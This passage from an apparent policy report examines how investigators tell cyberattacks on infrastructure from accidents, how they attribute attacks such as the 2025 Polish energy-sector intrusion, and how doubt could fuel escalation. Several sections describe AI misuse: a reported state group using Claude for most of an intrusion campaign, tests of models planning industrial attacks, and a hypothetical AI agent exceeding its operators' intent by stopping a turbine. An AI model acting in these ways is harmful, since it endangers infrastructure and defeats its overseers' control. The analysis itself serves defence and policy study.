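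The vehicle may not have kept the image. Eight cameras that each take 30 two-megapixel colour pictures a second produce about 1.4 gigabytes of raw data per second, or 5 terabytes per hour. A developer might therefore compress the pictures, which can erase a faint pattern, or save full data only around events such as hard braking. If the model misses an obstacle, nothing may trigger a recording until the collision.

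Replaying the event doesn't always help. Some language models choose their words partly at random, and other systems can behave differently depending on which calculation finishes first. If a mistake recurs in 3% of replays, a team that runs 20 replays has only a 46% chance of seeing it. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the event.

Drift creates a similar problem over months. Suppose a utility's demand forecast is wrong by 1% in May and 4% in August. Customers may have bought air conditioners that the training data didn't reflect, or someone may have falsified the weather feed by a little more each week. The growing error looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an engineer would need to compare a saved copy of the feed with data from a second weather service.

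Other evidence is outside the computer, and an attacker can take down a sign or switch off a laser before anyone inspects the road.

### The case that automated vehicles leave better evidence

Automated vehicles also record far more than human drivers do. A driver who misses a stop sign may remember nothing useful, or may lie. A robotaxi may have video from several directions, laser measurements, a list of the objects it detected and the path it planned. Other cars in the fleet may have recorded the same sign minutes earlier. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo could report how many of its cars were in the area, how often they stopped and how most of the stops ended, which nobody could do for the human drivers on the same streets.

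This reply works well when a single robotaxi crashes, because a printed pattern large enough to cause the crash would probably be visible in the video. It is weaker when a whole fleet fails, because an intruder who reached the company's servers might alter the logs, and because the company decides what to release. Outsiders still can't tell whether tampering caused the "system failure" in Wuhan. The reply hardly applies to home batteries and small pump controllers, which don't keep comparable records.

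In the best-documented disputes over whether a failure was an attack, nobody has shown that a learned model was at fault. These disputes therefore show how hard it is to tell an attack from an accident when ordinary equipment fails.

### The Oldsmar water plant

On the morning of 5 February 2021, an employee at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw someone log in remotely and ignored it, because colleagues often logged in that way. At about 1:30 p.m. the setting for lye, which controls the water's acidity, jumped from 100 parts per million to 11,000, and an employee changed it back. Three days later the county sheriff blamed "a bad actor", and major news outlets reported an attempt to poison the town, as CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* recounts.

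Water-ISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, raised the possibility of a typing error early on. Someone may have meant to enter 110 but failed to delete two old zeros, making the entry 11,000.

Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (March 2023) reported that the former city manager, Al Braithwaite, had called the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes. He said a four-month FBI investigation had found no evidence of outside access. By this account, the employee officials had praised for catching the change had probably made it by mistake.

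The FBI told CyberScoop only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The ABC Action News headline *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* overstated this. The sheriff's office said its case was still open. User error is the most likely explanation, but nobody has published proof.

Some of the evidence for an attack was weak from the start. The plant still used Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting, and Oldsmar passwords had appeared in a data leak days earlier. Both made a break-in easier, but many utilities that nobody attacked probably had similar weaknesses.

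The story influenced policy before doubts about it became widely known. CISA's director cited Oldsmar to support a $1 billion grant programme, and an Environmental Protection Agency official mentioned it when the government announced new security rules for water systems.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:32 on 28 April 2025, power stations in Spain began to disconnect. The grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, cutting power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. According to Digital Substation, restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

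That afternoon the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that the government had no conclusive information and had not ruled out any hypothesis. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, soon provisionally ruled out a cyberattack, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. A judge still opened an investigation into possible cyberterrorism the day after the blackout.

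Ruling out an attack on a national grid takes a lot of work. After the April 2025 blackout, Spain's military cyber command visited five control centres, and a government cybersecurity office made twelve more visits. Police examined 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica for any mention of an intrusion. None of the three found signs of an attack, according to El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025*. The judge closed the case in January 2026, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026).

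In October 2025, a first report on the Iberian blackout from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identified excessive voltage as the immediate cause. The association's chair said that nothing pointed to a cyberattack, although some data were missing and some losses of generation remained unexplained, according to IENE's *Iberian Blackout Was First Known Caused by Excessive Voltage, Report Says*.

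The final report (ENTSO-E, 2026), published in March, described a combination of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that cut their output or disconnected. Voltage rose quickly, and more generators disconnected in a cascade. This explanation accounts for the collapse without an attack, so it is much stronger evidence against one than the failed search for an intruder alone.

The companies still disagree about who was at fault for the Iberian blackout. Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the head of the power companies' association accused Red Eléctrica of running the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from large spinning generators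 that help control voltage. In December 2026 the Spanish regulator was still preparing its first fines, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

### The American outages of November 2026

Several large American systems failed within a week in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) dates the first failure, at Microsoft, to 11 November. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide on 13 November. Systems at United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase failed on 16 November, and systems at Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) failed the next day.

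Senator Josh Hawley said that if the string of tech outages was a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" (The Straits Times, *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’*, 2026). The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. On 18 November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes" (Gooding, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*, 2026).

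Even if some of the outages were linked, they could have had an innocent common cause. Clayton blamed the NSA outage on urgent repairs to a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped to find the flaw, and many organisations were hurrying to fix it at the same time. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, instead blamed staff cuts and AI-written code, but The Straits Times noted no evidence that job losses had caused any of the outages. The PHP repairs can't fully explain the outages, because Microsoft's trouble came partly from a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and the FAA's began with a new router.

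The cluster may also have looked more unusual than it was because, after one big failure, people notice smaller ones they would normally ignore. The security journalist Zack Whittaker pointed out that a Microsoft outage in September had lasted longer but received less coverage (Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up*).

The explanation for the grounded flights changed repeatedly. The day after the grounding, the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed either contractor error or faulty equipment. The contractor, L3Harris, later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker said its device had worked as the installer configured it (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

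On 1 December the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress a fuller account. He said a technician in Arkansas had forced through the router's installation on a fibre-optic line without knowing that the line was flawed. The installation set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the messages spread through the national network (MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026)). The next day Duffy instead blamed the contractor's configuration of the router (ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026)).

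| Failure | Time until officials publicly doubted or denied an attack | Time until the fullest explanation so far | Still in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oldsmar | About two years | No complete explanation | Whether anyone broke in |
| Iberian blackout | Days, provisionally; over eight months for the court | Almost 11 months | Which companies were at fault |
| US flight stoppage | Four days at most | 18 days | Whether the main fault was the router, its configuration or the line |

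In the same month, a person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that a cyberattack had breached an unclassified CIA system. The other failures were probably accidents, but investigators could not assume that every failure was an accident.

### Why a crisis changes how people read the evidence

Whittaker's experience over more than a decade is that large outages are almost never cyberattacks. Bayes' rule shows how far suspicious evidence should change that starting assumption. Let p be the probability of an attack before anyone sees the evidence, and let L be how many times as likely the evidence is under an attack as under an accident. The probability of an attack then becomes

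Lp / (Lp + 1 − p).

Suppose an unfamiliar login precedes 50% of attacks and 10% of accidents, so L is 5. Suppose also that in calm times 1% of failures are attacks. Out of 1,000 failures, 10 are attacks and 990 are accidents, and the login precedes 5 of the attacks and 99 of the accidents. The probability that a failure with such a login is an attack is therefore 5/104, or about 5%.

Suppose that during a crisis 20% of failures are attacks, so that 1,000 failures include 200 attacks and 800 accidents. If the login appears before 100 of the attacks and 80 of the accidents, the probability that a failure preceded by the login is an attack is 100/180, or about 56%. An analyst who assumed that attacks were much rarer could agree about what the log shows and still think an accident very likely. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

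It can be reasonable to start with a higher probability of an attack. A hostile government has more reason to attack during a crisis, and The Straits Times reported that clients of the insurance firm Marsh had 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. Anxiety is a worse reason, because a run of accidents can make people more afraid of an attack without making one more likely. *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears* (Gooding, 2026) reported that after the November outages, Senator Elissa Slotkin called Americans "jittery" and said that she feared a "cyber 9/11".

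Analysts can also count the same evidence twice. In the crisis example, a second, independent clue of equal strength would raise the probability from 56% to 86%. If the second clue is only an alarm that the same login set off, the probability should stay at 56%.

Finding no trace of an intruder is evidence of an accident, but its strength depends on the records. Suppose investigators would find traces of 90% of attacks, and accidents leave none. A search that finds nothing then lowers the probability of an attack from 20% to about 2%. If poor records mean investigators would find traces of only 20% of attacks, finding nothing lowers it only to about 17%. Immature AI could make the second situation more common, because its owners may not have saved the inputs or may be unable to interpret them. People's conclusions would then depend mostly on what they believed before the failure.

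### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small faults will inevitably combine into a serious accident that operators can't understand in time if a system is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't foresee, and tight coupling means the system has so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. Extra safety equipment may not prevent such accidents, because it adds more parts that can interact.

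The American flight stoppage fits this description well. A flawed line and a badly installed router in one remote town disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic. The flood of messages started on a backup line meant to make the network safer. Bedford told Congress that the size of the effect was a surprise.

If Perrow is right, being unable to explain a failure is weak evidence of an attack, because accidents in such systems are often hard to explain too. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio L is close to 1. Learned controllers could worsen both of Perrow's conditions, since they can react to one another in ways nobody designed and act before a person can intervene.

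Other researchers objected that Perrow underestimated how well good organisations can prevent accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed much of this safety record to training, backup arrangements and close attention to small errors. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so even decades of safe operation would not refute it.

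The flight stoppage also gives these critics some support. According to Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, more than 4,000 planes landed safely after the order to stop departures. L3Harris had carried out similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. Technicians had also tried and failed to install the same router on 21 October. If they had investigated that failure, they might have found the flawed line three weeks before it helped ground the country's flights.

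## Identifying who carried out an attack

Once investigators know that a power plant or a fleet of vehicles was attacked, they have to find out who did it. This could mean identifying the computer used, the people who operated it or the government they worked for, and each requires different evidence. After hackers attacked Poland's energy sector in December 2025, every major investigation pointed towards Russia, but investigators disagreed about which Russian intelligence service was involved.

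### The machine, its operator and the state

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) uses an invented case to show the difference between identifying the computer used in an attack, the person operating it and the party ultimately responsible. An intruder in Greece takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco by routing traffic through a hijacked home computer that belongs to an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas. The intruder is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. Two weeks earlier, the group's leader had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The friend complained about activity at the San Francisco site, but neither mentioned hacking.

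The machines used in an attack are usually the easiest part to identify. For example, logs in San Francisco may contain the internet address of a computer in Arkansas, and the internet provider may be able to name the customer. The customer's computer may in turn contain a program that contacts an address in Greece. Each step can require a court order or another country's help, and the trail ends if someone has deleted the logs. Investigators can also use decoy computers that record what intruders do, or sensors that an intelligence agency has already placed in a likely attacker's network. Such sensors reportedly helped the United States blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures.

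Finding the computer in Greece doesn't show who was using it. To identify the operator, investigators compare the intruder's programs, servers and targets with those in past attacks. They may also have informants or intercepted messages. In Lin's example, the intruder had asked about the site's security on a private forum that an American agency had infiltrated. Security companies usually name a group rather than a person. A group is a cluster of past intrusions with similar methods, and each company defines and names these groups slightly differently.

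Whether a state is responsible for an attack is partly a legal question. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, and for private hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. An official's casual complaint would probably not count as an instruction, even if it gave a crime group the idea for the attack. Whether a state is responsible also affects how the victim may lawfully respond. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* describes both technical and legal hurdles for a state that wants to respond in self-defence.

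Tracing an attack to a state takes several steps, and each adds doubt. In a hypothetical case, suppose investigators are 95% sure that they have found the right servers. If they have, they are 80% sure which group was using them, and if they are right about the group, they are 90% sure which state it works for. The probability that all three conclusions are correct is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 68%. Separate evidence, such as an intercepted order, could raise that probability.

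### A matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan (2014) argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that attribution is a matter of degree, whereas many earlier writers had treated it as a technical problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. In their account, investigators reduce uncertainty on three levels: tactical (how the intruder got in), operational (the overall design of the attack and what kind of attacker would carry it out) and strategic (who is responsible, why they did it and how to respond). Uncertainty usually grows towards the strategic level, because investigators can learn from a log how someone entered a network but not what they hoped to achieve.

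Rid and Buchanan summarised their view as "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the quality of attribution depends on how much effort a government puts into it. Good attribution takes many kinds of specialist and a lot of time, which governments commit mainly when the damage is serious or the political stakes are high. Governments may therefore never fully investigate an intrusion that causes no obvious harm. This is a particular problem for attacks on forecasting models and other AI components that slightly worsen a system's performance without causing a visible failure.

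Analysts often label their judgements with terms such as "medium confidence". The labels are useful for comparing judgements from one organisation, but organisations don't share a common scale, so two companies that both report medium confidence may have different probabilities in mind. Governments also have no agreed standard of proof for accusing each other.

A public accusation is a political decision as well as a factual one. A government that is sure of the culprit may stay silent to protect an informant or avoid pressure to retaliate. *Understanding transnational attribution* (Kuerbis, Badiei and colleagues) also notes that the decision to go public depends on the political stakes. The European Union openly treats joint accusations as a diplomatic tool. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists them alongside sanctions as ways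 to make attacks less worthwhile. A government's silence is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know who was responsible, and the date of an accusation doesn't show when the government reached its conclusion.

### Olympic Destroyer and planted evidence

Attackers can also plant evidence to frame someone else. In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer hit the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), it temporarily paralysed computer systems before the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors.

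Researchers soon found evidence pointing to several different suspects in the 2018 attack on Olympic Games IT systems. SecurityWeek reported that Intezer, a company that looks for reused code, had found links to China. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found signs of Lazarus, a North Korean group, and of Fancy Bear, a group widely believed to work for the Russian government. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) warned within days that such a mixture of clues might be deliberate.

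The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. Some programming tools leave a hidden record, called a Rich header, that describes the tools used to build a program and can serve as a fingerprint. According to Security Affairs, Kaspersky's automated system for comparing programs found a 100% match between the header in Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus. Other evidence was inconsistent with the match, and Kaspersky's analysts, who had access to an infected server at a hotel near the Games, concluded that someone had forged the header. Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* describes attackers who otherwise made almost no mistakes.

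Under Bayes' rule, the possibility of forgery can greatly weaken the fingerprint as evidence. Suppose the fingerprint appears in 90% of Lazarus's programs and, if nobody forges it, in 0.1% of other attackers' programs. It is then 900 times as likely to appear if Lazarus is responsible than if another attacker is. If there is a 10% chance that another attacker would copy it, that ratio falls to about 9. But a forger has to do more than copy one header, because the servers, the targets and any intercepted messages also have to fit the false story.

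Formal accusations did not come until October 2020, 32 months after the attack. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a legal case study, cites a British government announcement that blamed Russia. That month, the US Justice Department also published charges against six Russians over attacks by a group called Sandworm. ESET, a Slovak security company, also blames Sandworm for Olympic Destroyer. Analysts commonly identify the group as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

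### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather and snowstorms, attackers struck dozens of Polish energy sites. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, led the investigation. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The attackers made no ransom demand and seemed to want only to destroy.

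The wind and solar farms had poor protection. Each had a firewall with a remote login that anyone on the internet could reach and that required only a password. Some of the firewalls had run software with known flaws for long periods. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords at several sites, so one stolen password could have given an attacker access to many of them. Much of the equipment behind the firewalls still had the manufacturers' default passwords.

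The attackers used this access to corrupt or erase the software on the controllers that connect the farms to the local grid companies. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely. CERT Polska thought the attackers could have interrupted generation too, but losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

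Preparation at the large heat and power plant had taken much longer. Someone was exploring its network and stealing data as early as March 2025, though CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that this was the same group that returned late in the year. On 29 December the attackers tried to spread DynoWiper, a program that destroys files, but the plant's security software blocked it. ESET, which made that software, found that the attackers modified DynoWiper and tried twice more that day, apparently without success.

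A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes how attackers stopped several of the plant's industrial controllers at about 7 a.m., shutting down a steam turbine and the water treatment. Staff restored both quickly, and no customers lost heat or power. Contractors were working at the plant that day, so its managers at first assumed they had made a mistake. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the other attacks.

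The attackers had reached the smaller plant through a wind farm, where they entered a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its equipment. On that network they found a controller at the plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack by this route, but believes similar networks are common in other countries. The attackers erased or damaged the devices they had passed through. Staff then accidentally deleted more evidence by resetting the controllers to get the plant running again. Investigators took more than three months to reconstruct the route.

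Accounts of the danger differ. The British government said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, and The Record reported that Polish authorities had given a similar warning in January. Ormiston (2026) wrote that up to half a million could have lost heating, which is closer to CERT Polska's description of the large plant. One senior Polish minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the system was never at risk, and CERT Polska's analysis of the wind and solar farms supports him.

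CERT Polska's reports don't mention any AI component that the attackers exploited. The attackers needed only exposed logins and default passwords to get in.

### Two agencies, one state

Investigators published their first judgements within weeks.

| Who | Date | Days after the attack | Whom they named | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESET | 23 January 2026 | 25 | Sandworm (GRU) | Medium |
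| Dragos | By 30 January 2026 | 32 at most | Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm | Moderate |
| CERT Polska | 30 January 2026 | 32 | Static Tundra (FSB) | None |
| UK and EU | 13 July 2026 | 196 | Centre 16 of the FSB | None |

ESET (2026) focused on the malware, DynoWiper, which worked and was distributed much like an earlier program that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Sandworm had often attacked energy companies, and ESET knew of no other group that had recently used such malware in the European Union. However, Sandworm had usually spied on Polish companies or disguised its attacks as extortion, while the December attack was openly destructive. Dragos, which had helped respond to the attack, reached a similar conclusion in *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*.

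CERT Polska also compared DynoWiper with Sandworm's earlier programs, but considered the similarities too general to show who wrote it. It relied instead on the hacked servers and routers the attackers had worked through. These largely matched a network that Cisco and the FBI had already linked to Static Tundra, a group with a long interest in the energy sector. According to The Hacker News, analysts link this group to Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence unit. The attribution to Static Tundra also had a weakness, because nobody had publicly blamed the group for a destructive attack before.

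These judgements are less contradictory than they look. ESET later said that its medium confidence applied only to the file-destroying software, because it couldn't see how the attackers had first got in. Another group might have broken in and then handed over the access, as ESET had seen happen with Sandworm's targets in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska couldn't determine whether Sandworm had taken part. But it found that the attackers had also used the Static Tundra network when they deployed the destructive software, which fits poorly with the idea that one group broke in and another then took over completely.

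On 13 July 2026, the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* attributed the attack on Poland's energy grid to the FSB's Centre 16, and the European Union's *Cyber / Russia* accused the same unit of sabotaging Polish heat and power plants. Neither statement gave a confidence level or explained the evidence. The UK and EU may have had secret intelligence that confirmed CERT Polska's finding, but the public can't check this. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU's accusation.

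The allies had to coordinate penalties to accompany the announcement, so the 196 days don't measure how long it took to identify the culprit. Britain sanctioned 24 people and organisations, and the EU sanctioned 13. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* noted that Centre 16 itself was not on the new EU list. Nextgov's *Russian hackers exploit weak router security to breach critical infrastructure* (2026) reported that on the day of the announcement, the United States and 12 partner countries warned that Centre 16 was breaking into badly protected routers around the world. Russia denies carrying out such attacks. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reported that President Vladimir Putin had called European accusations baseless a month earlier.

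The disagreement was about which Russian agency carried out the attack, not whether Russia did. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 55% chance that it was the FSB, a 35% chance that it was the GRU, and a 10% chance that it was someone else. Both agencies are part of the Russian state, so the analyst is 90% sure that Russia was responsible. Which of the two acted doesn't matter for legal responsibility. It matters more for choosing whom to sanction and predicting what the attackers will do next.

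### How AI weakens an old clue

The difficulty of an attack has long helped investigators identify who carried it out. If only a few groups could have stopped a turbine, investigators can start with a short list of suspects. *Honing Cyber Attribution* recommends a version of this method, in which investigators work out which states had the capacity and incentive to use hackers for an attack before looking at its details. A shorter list reduces the risk of blaming an innocent country.

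A clue leaves more doubt about who carried out an attack if AI gives more groups the necessary skills. If five groups could have carried out the attack and all are equally likely, each has a probability of 20%. A clue that is 20 times as likely to be found if one particular group did it as if any other did raises that group's probability to 83%. If AI increases the number of capable groups to 50, each starts at 2%, and the same clue raises the probability only to 29%.

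There is already some evidence that AI helps attackers in this way. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80% to 90% of the work. The case shows how much of the work an attacker can delegate, although the suspects were already a capable group and did not attack industrial equipment.

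Attacking industrial equipment used to require unusual expertise, because attackers had to study technical manuals or obtain the devices. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that AI is reducing the time and knowledge needed. US officials had warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that played a key role in the 2026 attacks on American water systems. Experts told Sabin that AI was making existing weaknesses easier to exploit without changing the basic methods of attack.

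The security company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems when given information about the targets. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported that three of the models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. The best model that anyone could download succeeded 36.2% of the time. Frenos didn't name the models. An attacker would still have to carry out the plan on equipment that may not match the description, but a group that couldn't have written such a plan itself might now be able to get one from an AI model.

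AI can also remove clues from the attackers' software. Programmers have habits, such as how they name things and arrange their code, that investigators use to connect one program with another. The attackers used a different file-destroying script, LazyWiper, against the Polish manufacturing company, and CERT Polska thinks a language model largely wrote it. The code contained odd comments that a human programmer would probably not have written, but nothing that could help identify the attackers. The model didn't make them more skilful in this case. The script's method of destroying files was supposed to be fast, but was slower than overwriting them completely.

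AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, can also make it harder to infer what an attacker intended. Suppose an intelligence agency tells an AI agent to map a power company's network, and the agent stops a turbine while testing whether a password works. Investigators might correctly identify the agency but wrongly conclude that it wanted to cut off the power. The agency's officers might not know at first that their agent was the cause. The state would probably remain responsible for the damage, since its own officers launched the agent.

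These changes matter less when an attack's difficulty was never the main clue to who carried it out. Many groups could have done most of the Polish attack, which required only patience and targets with weak passwords. CERT Polska based its attribution on the servers and routers the attackers used, and a language model doesn't automatically give its user a new network of hacked routers. Motive also narrows the list of suspects, since a criminal gang with excellent AI tools still has little reason to destroy equipment at a wind farm without asking for money.

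### How AI could help investigators

When an attacker uses a commercial AI model, the provider may keep the instructions, the times they arrived and details of the paying account. These records can reveal more than an ordinary server log, because the attacker has to explain to the model what to do. Anthropic discovered the 2025 intrusions from activity on its own service, and could then warn the victims and the authorities. Without the AI, much of that work would have taken place on computers that no outside company could see.

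A careful attacker can stay out of an AI provider's logs by downloading a model and running it on private hardware. In Frenos's test, the best downloadable model did better than three of the frontier models, so an attacker may lose little ability by giving up a commercial service. Attackers can also use stolen accounts, or a provider in a country that won't share its records. Provider logs are therefore most likely to expose attackers who are careless or who need the best models. An attacker could also leave false instructions in an account to incriminate someone else, much as the creators of Olympic Destroyer forged a fingerprint.

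AI could also speed up the investigation. To reconstruct the attack on the smaller Polish plant, investigators compared timestamps in logs from a mobile operator, a wind farm and the plant, then tested one explanation after another. Software that reads many logs and suggests connections might shorten such work from months to days. But it couldn't recover the logs that the attackers and the plant's staff erased, and missing evidence was a large part of the difficulty.

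Investigators would also need to check the software's conclusions. Kaspersky's comparison system correctly reported that the header in Olympic Destroyer matched Lazarus, but human analysts had to notice that the rest of the evidence didn't fit. A language model that reads an attacker's files could encounter text written to mislead it, another case of prompt injection. An agency that used such a model to identify attackers without first testing it against planted evidence would be relying on immature AI.

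## How doubt about the attacker could lead to escalation

Poland's allies took more than six months to announce whom they blamed for the December 2025 attack on its energy sector. They could wait that long because no customers had lost heat or power. After a blackout that killed people, a government might have to decide within days whether to retaliate, while its analysts still disagreed about the culprit. It could strike an innocent country by mistake, or decide not to strike because it was unsure.

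### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Lin (2012), in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, distinguishes several kinds of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a government intends it, as when it blacks out a rival's capital to make the rival back down. It is inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but doesn't expect the other side to see the act as escalatory, as when it hides spying software in a rival's grid and the rival prepares for war. It is accidental when an operation has effects that nobody who ordered it intended, such as malware spreading from an office network to a power station. It is catalytic when a third party provokes two others into conflict.

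One conflict can combine several kinds of escalation. For example, malware might shut down a power station by accident, and the victim might respond by deliberately bombing the base the malware came from.

### Five paths from an incident to a conflict

| Path | What happens | What the victim concludes | How the conflict grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An accident read as an attack | During a crisis, a faulty model causes a blackout | A rival state caused it | The victim retaliates, and the rival responds to what looks like an unprovoked attack |
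| A third party's act blamed on a rival | Criminals or another state cause the blackout | The rival caused it | The victim and the rival retaliate against each other |
| Spying read as preparation | A state hides software in a rival's grid to collect information | An attack is about to begin | The victim strikes first |
| An AI agent exceeding its operator's intent | An agent sent to map a power company's network stops a turbine | The agent's government ordered the shutdown | The victim retaliates for an attack that nobody ordered |
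| An attacker who hopes to stay hidden | A state causes a blackout that it wouldn't have risked openly | Investigators identify the state after all | The victim retaliates more strongly than the attacker expected |

A failure of immature AI could easily look like an attack, because a shared model can fail in many places at once. If six substations fail in the same minute, it resembles a coordinated operation. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, adds that operators who would otherwise take the blame for a breakdown may be tempted to call it a cyberattack. Finding no trace of an intruder may not calm a suspicious government. Lin points out that if the rival is technically advanced, the government can attribute the missing traces to the rival's skill.

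In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke later said the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the United States went as far as sending a strike team there. The culprits were teenagers. The mistake didn't start a war, but officials had suspected Iraq because of the crisis rather than the evidence.

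A third party might also deliberately lead one country to blame another for an attack it didn't carry out. Lin suggests it could attack both sides during a time of tension, when each is ready to think the worst of the other. Acton finds it more plausible that such a mistake would happen by accident. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into the same American military systems, so the United States could find one country's software during a confrontation with another and blame the wrong country.

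Spying is easy to mistake for preparation for sabotage because both start the same way. Both require a way into the network and a weakness to exploit. They differ only in the payload, the software that carries out the intruder's task once inside. A spy's payload has to send information out. If the intruder can also send instructions in, a program that copies files could later be used to open circuit breakers. In 2010, investigators found malware on the Nasdaq stock exchange's servers and at first believed it could wipe out the whole exchange, but it later proved less destructive, according to Brake's *Strategic Risks of Ambiguity in Cyberspace*.

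Governments search their networks harder during a crisis, so they may find software that an intruder planted years earlier and conclude that an attack is coming. Even if both sides agree on what the software does, they may disagree about when the attack began. The victim may count from the day the intruder planted the software, while the intruder may count from the day it activates the software.

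Stanford FSI's *We Aren't Clashing into a Cyber Pearl Harbor* gives a current example. In the Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon, hackers broke into American water, power and transport systems, either to spy or to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. A Chinese government agency replied that the United States and its allies had staged the campaign. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examined how leaders and military organisations in the United States and China approach such operations. It concluded that the risk of inadvertent escalation in a future crisis between the two countries "cannot be dismissed".

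A runaway AI agent is a more speculative risk. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, suggested in Axios' *The Big One* that a state that already has access to another country's food or water systems could lose control of an agent and accidentally cause an outage. The seven former officials and security experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. After such an outage, the government that deployed the agent would find it hard to calm the victim. It would have to admit to spying to explain that the agent had exceeded its instructions, and the victim might doubt this explanation because a government that had ordered the outage could give the same one.

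A state that hopes to hide its role in an attack weighs the attack's value against the harm it expects from retaliation. Suppose retaliation would do it 100 units of harm, on the same scale it uses to value the attack. If it expects the victim to identify it and retaliate 90% of the time, the attack has to be worth more than 90 units. If it expects this only 20% of the time, the attack has to be worth more than 20. Conflict can follow if the state underestimates the damage it will do or the investigators' ability to identify it.

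### What carries over from nuclear weapons

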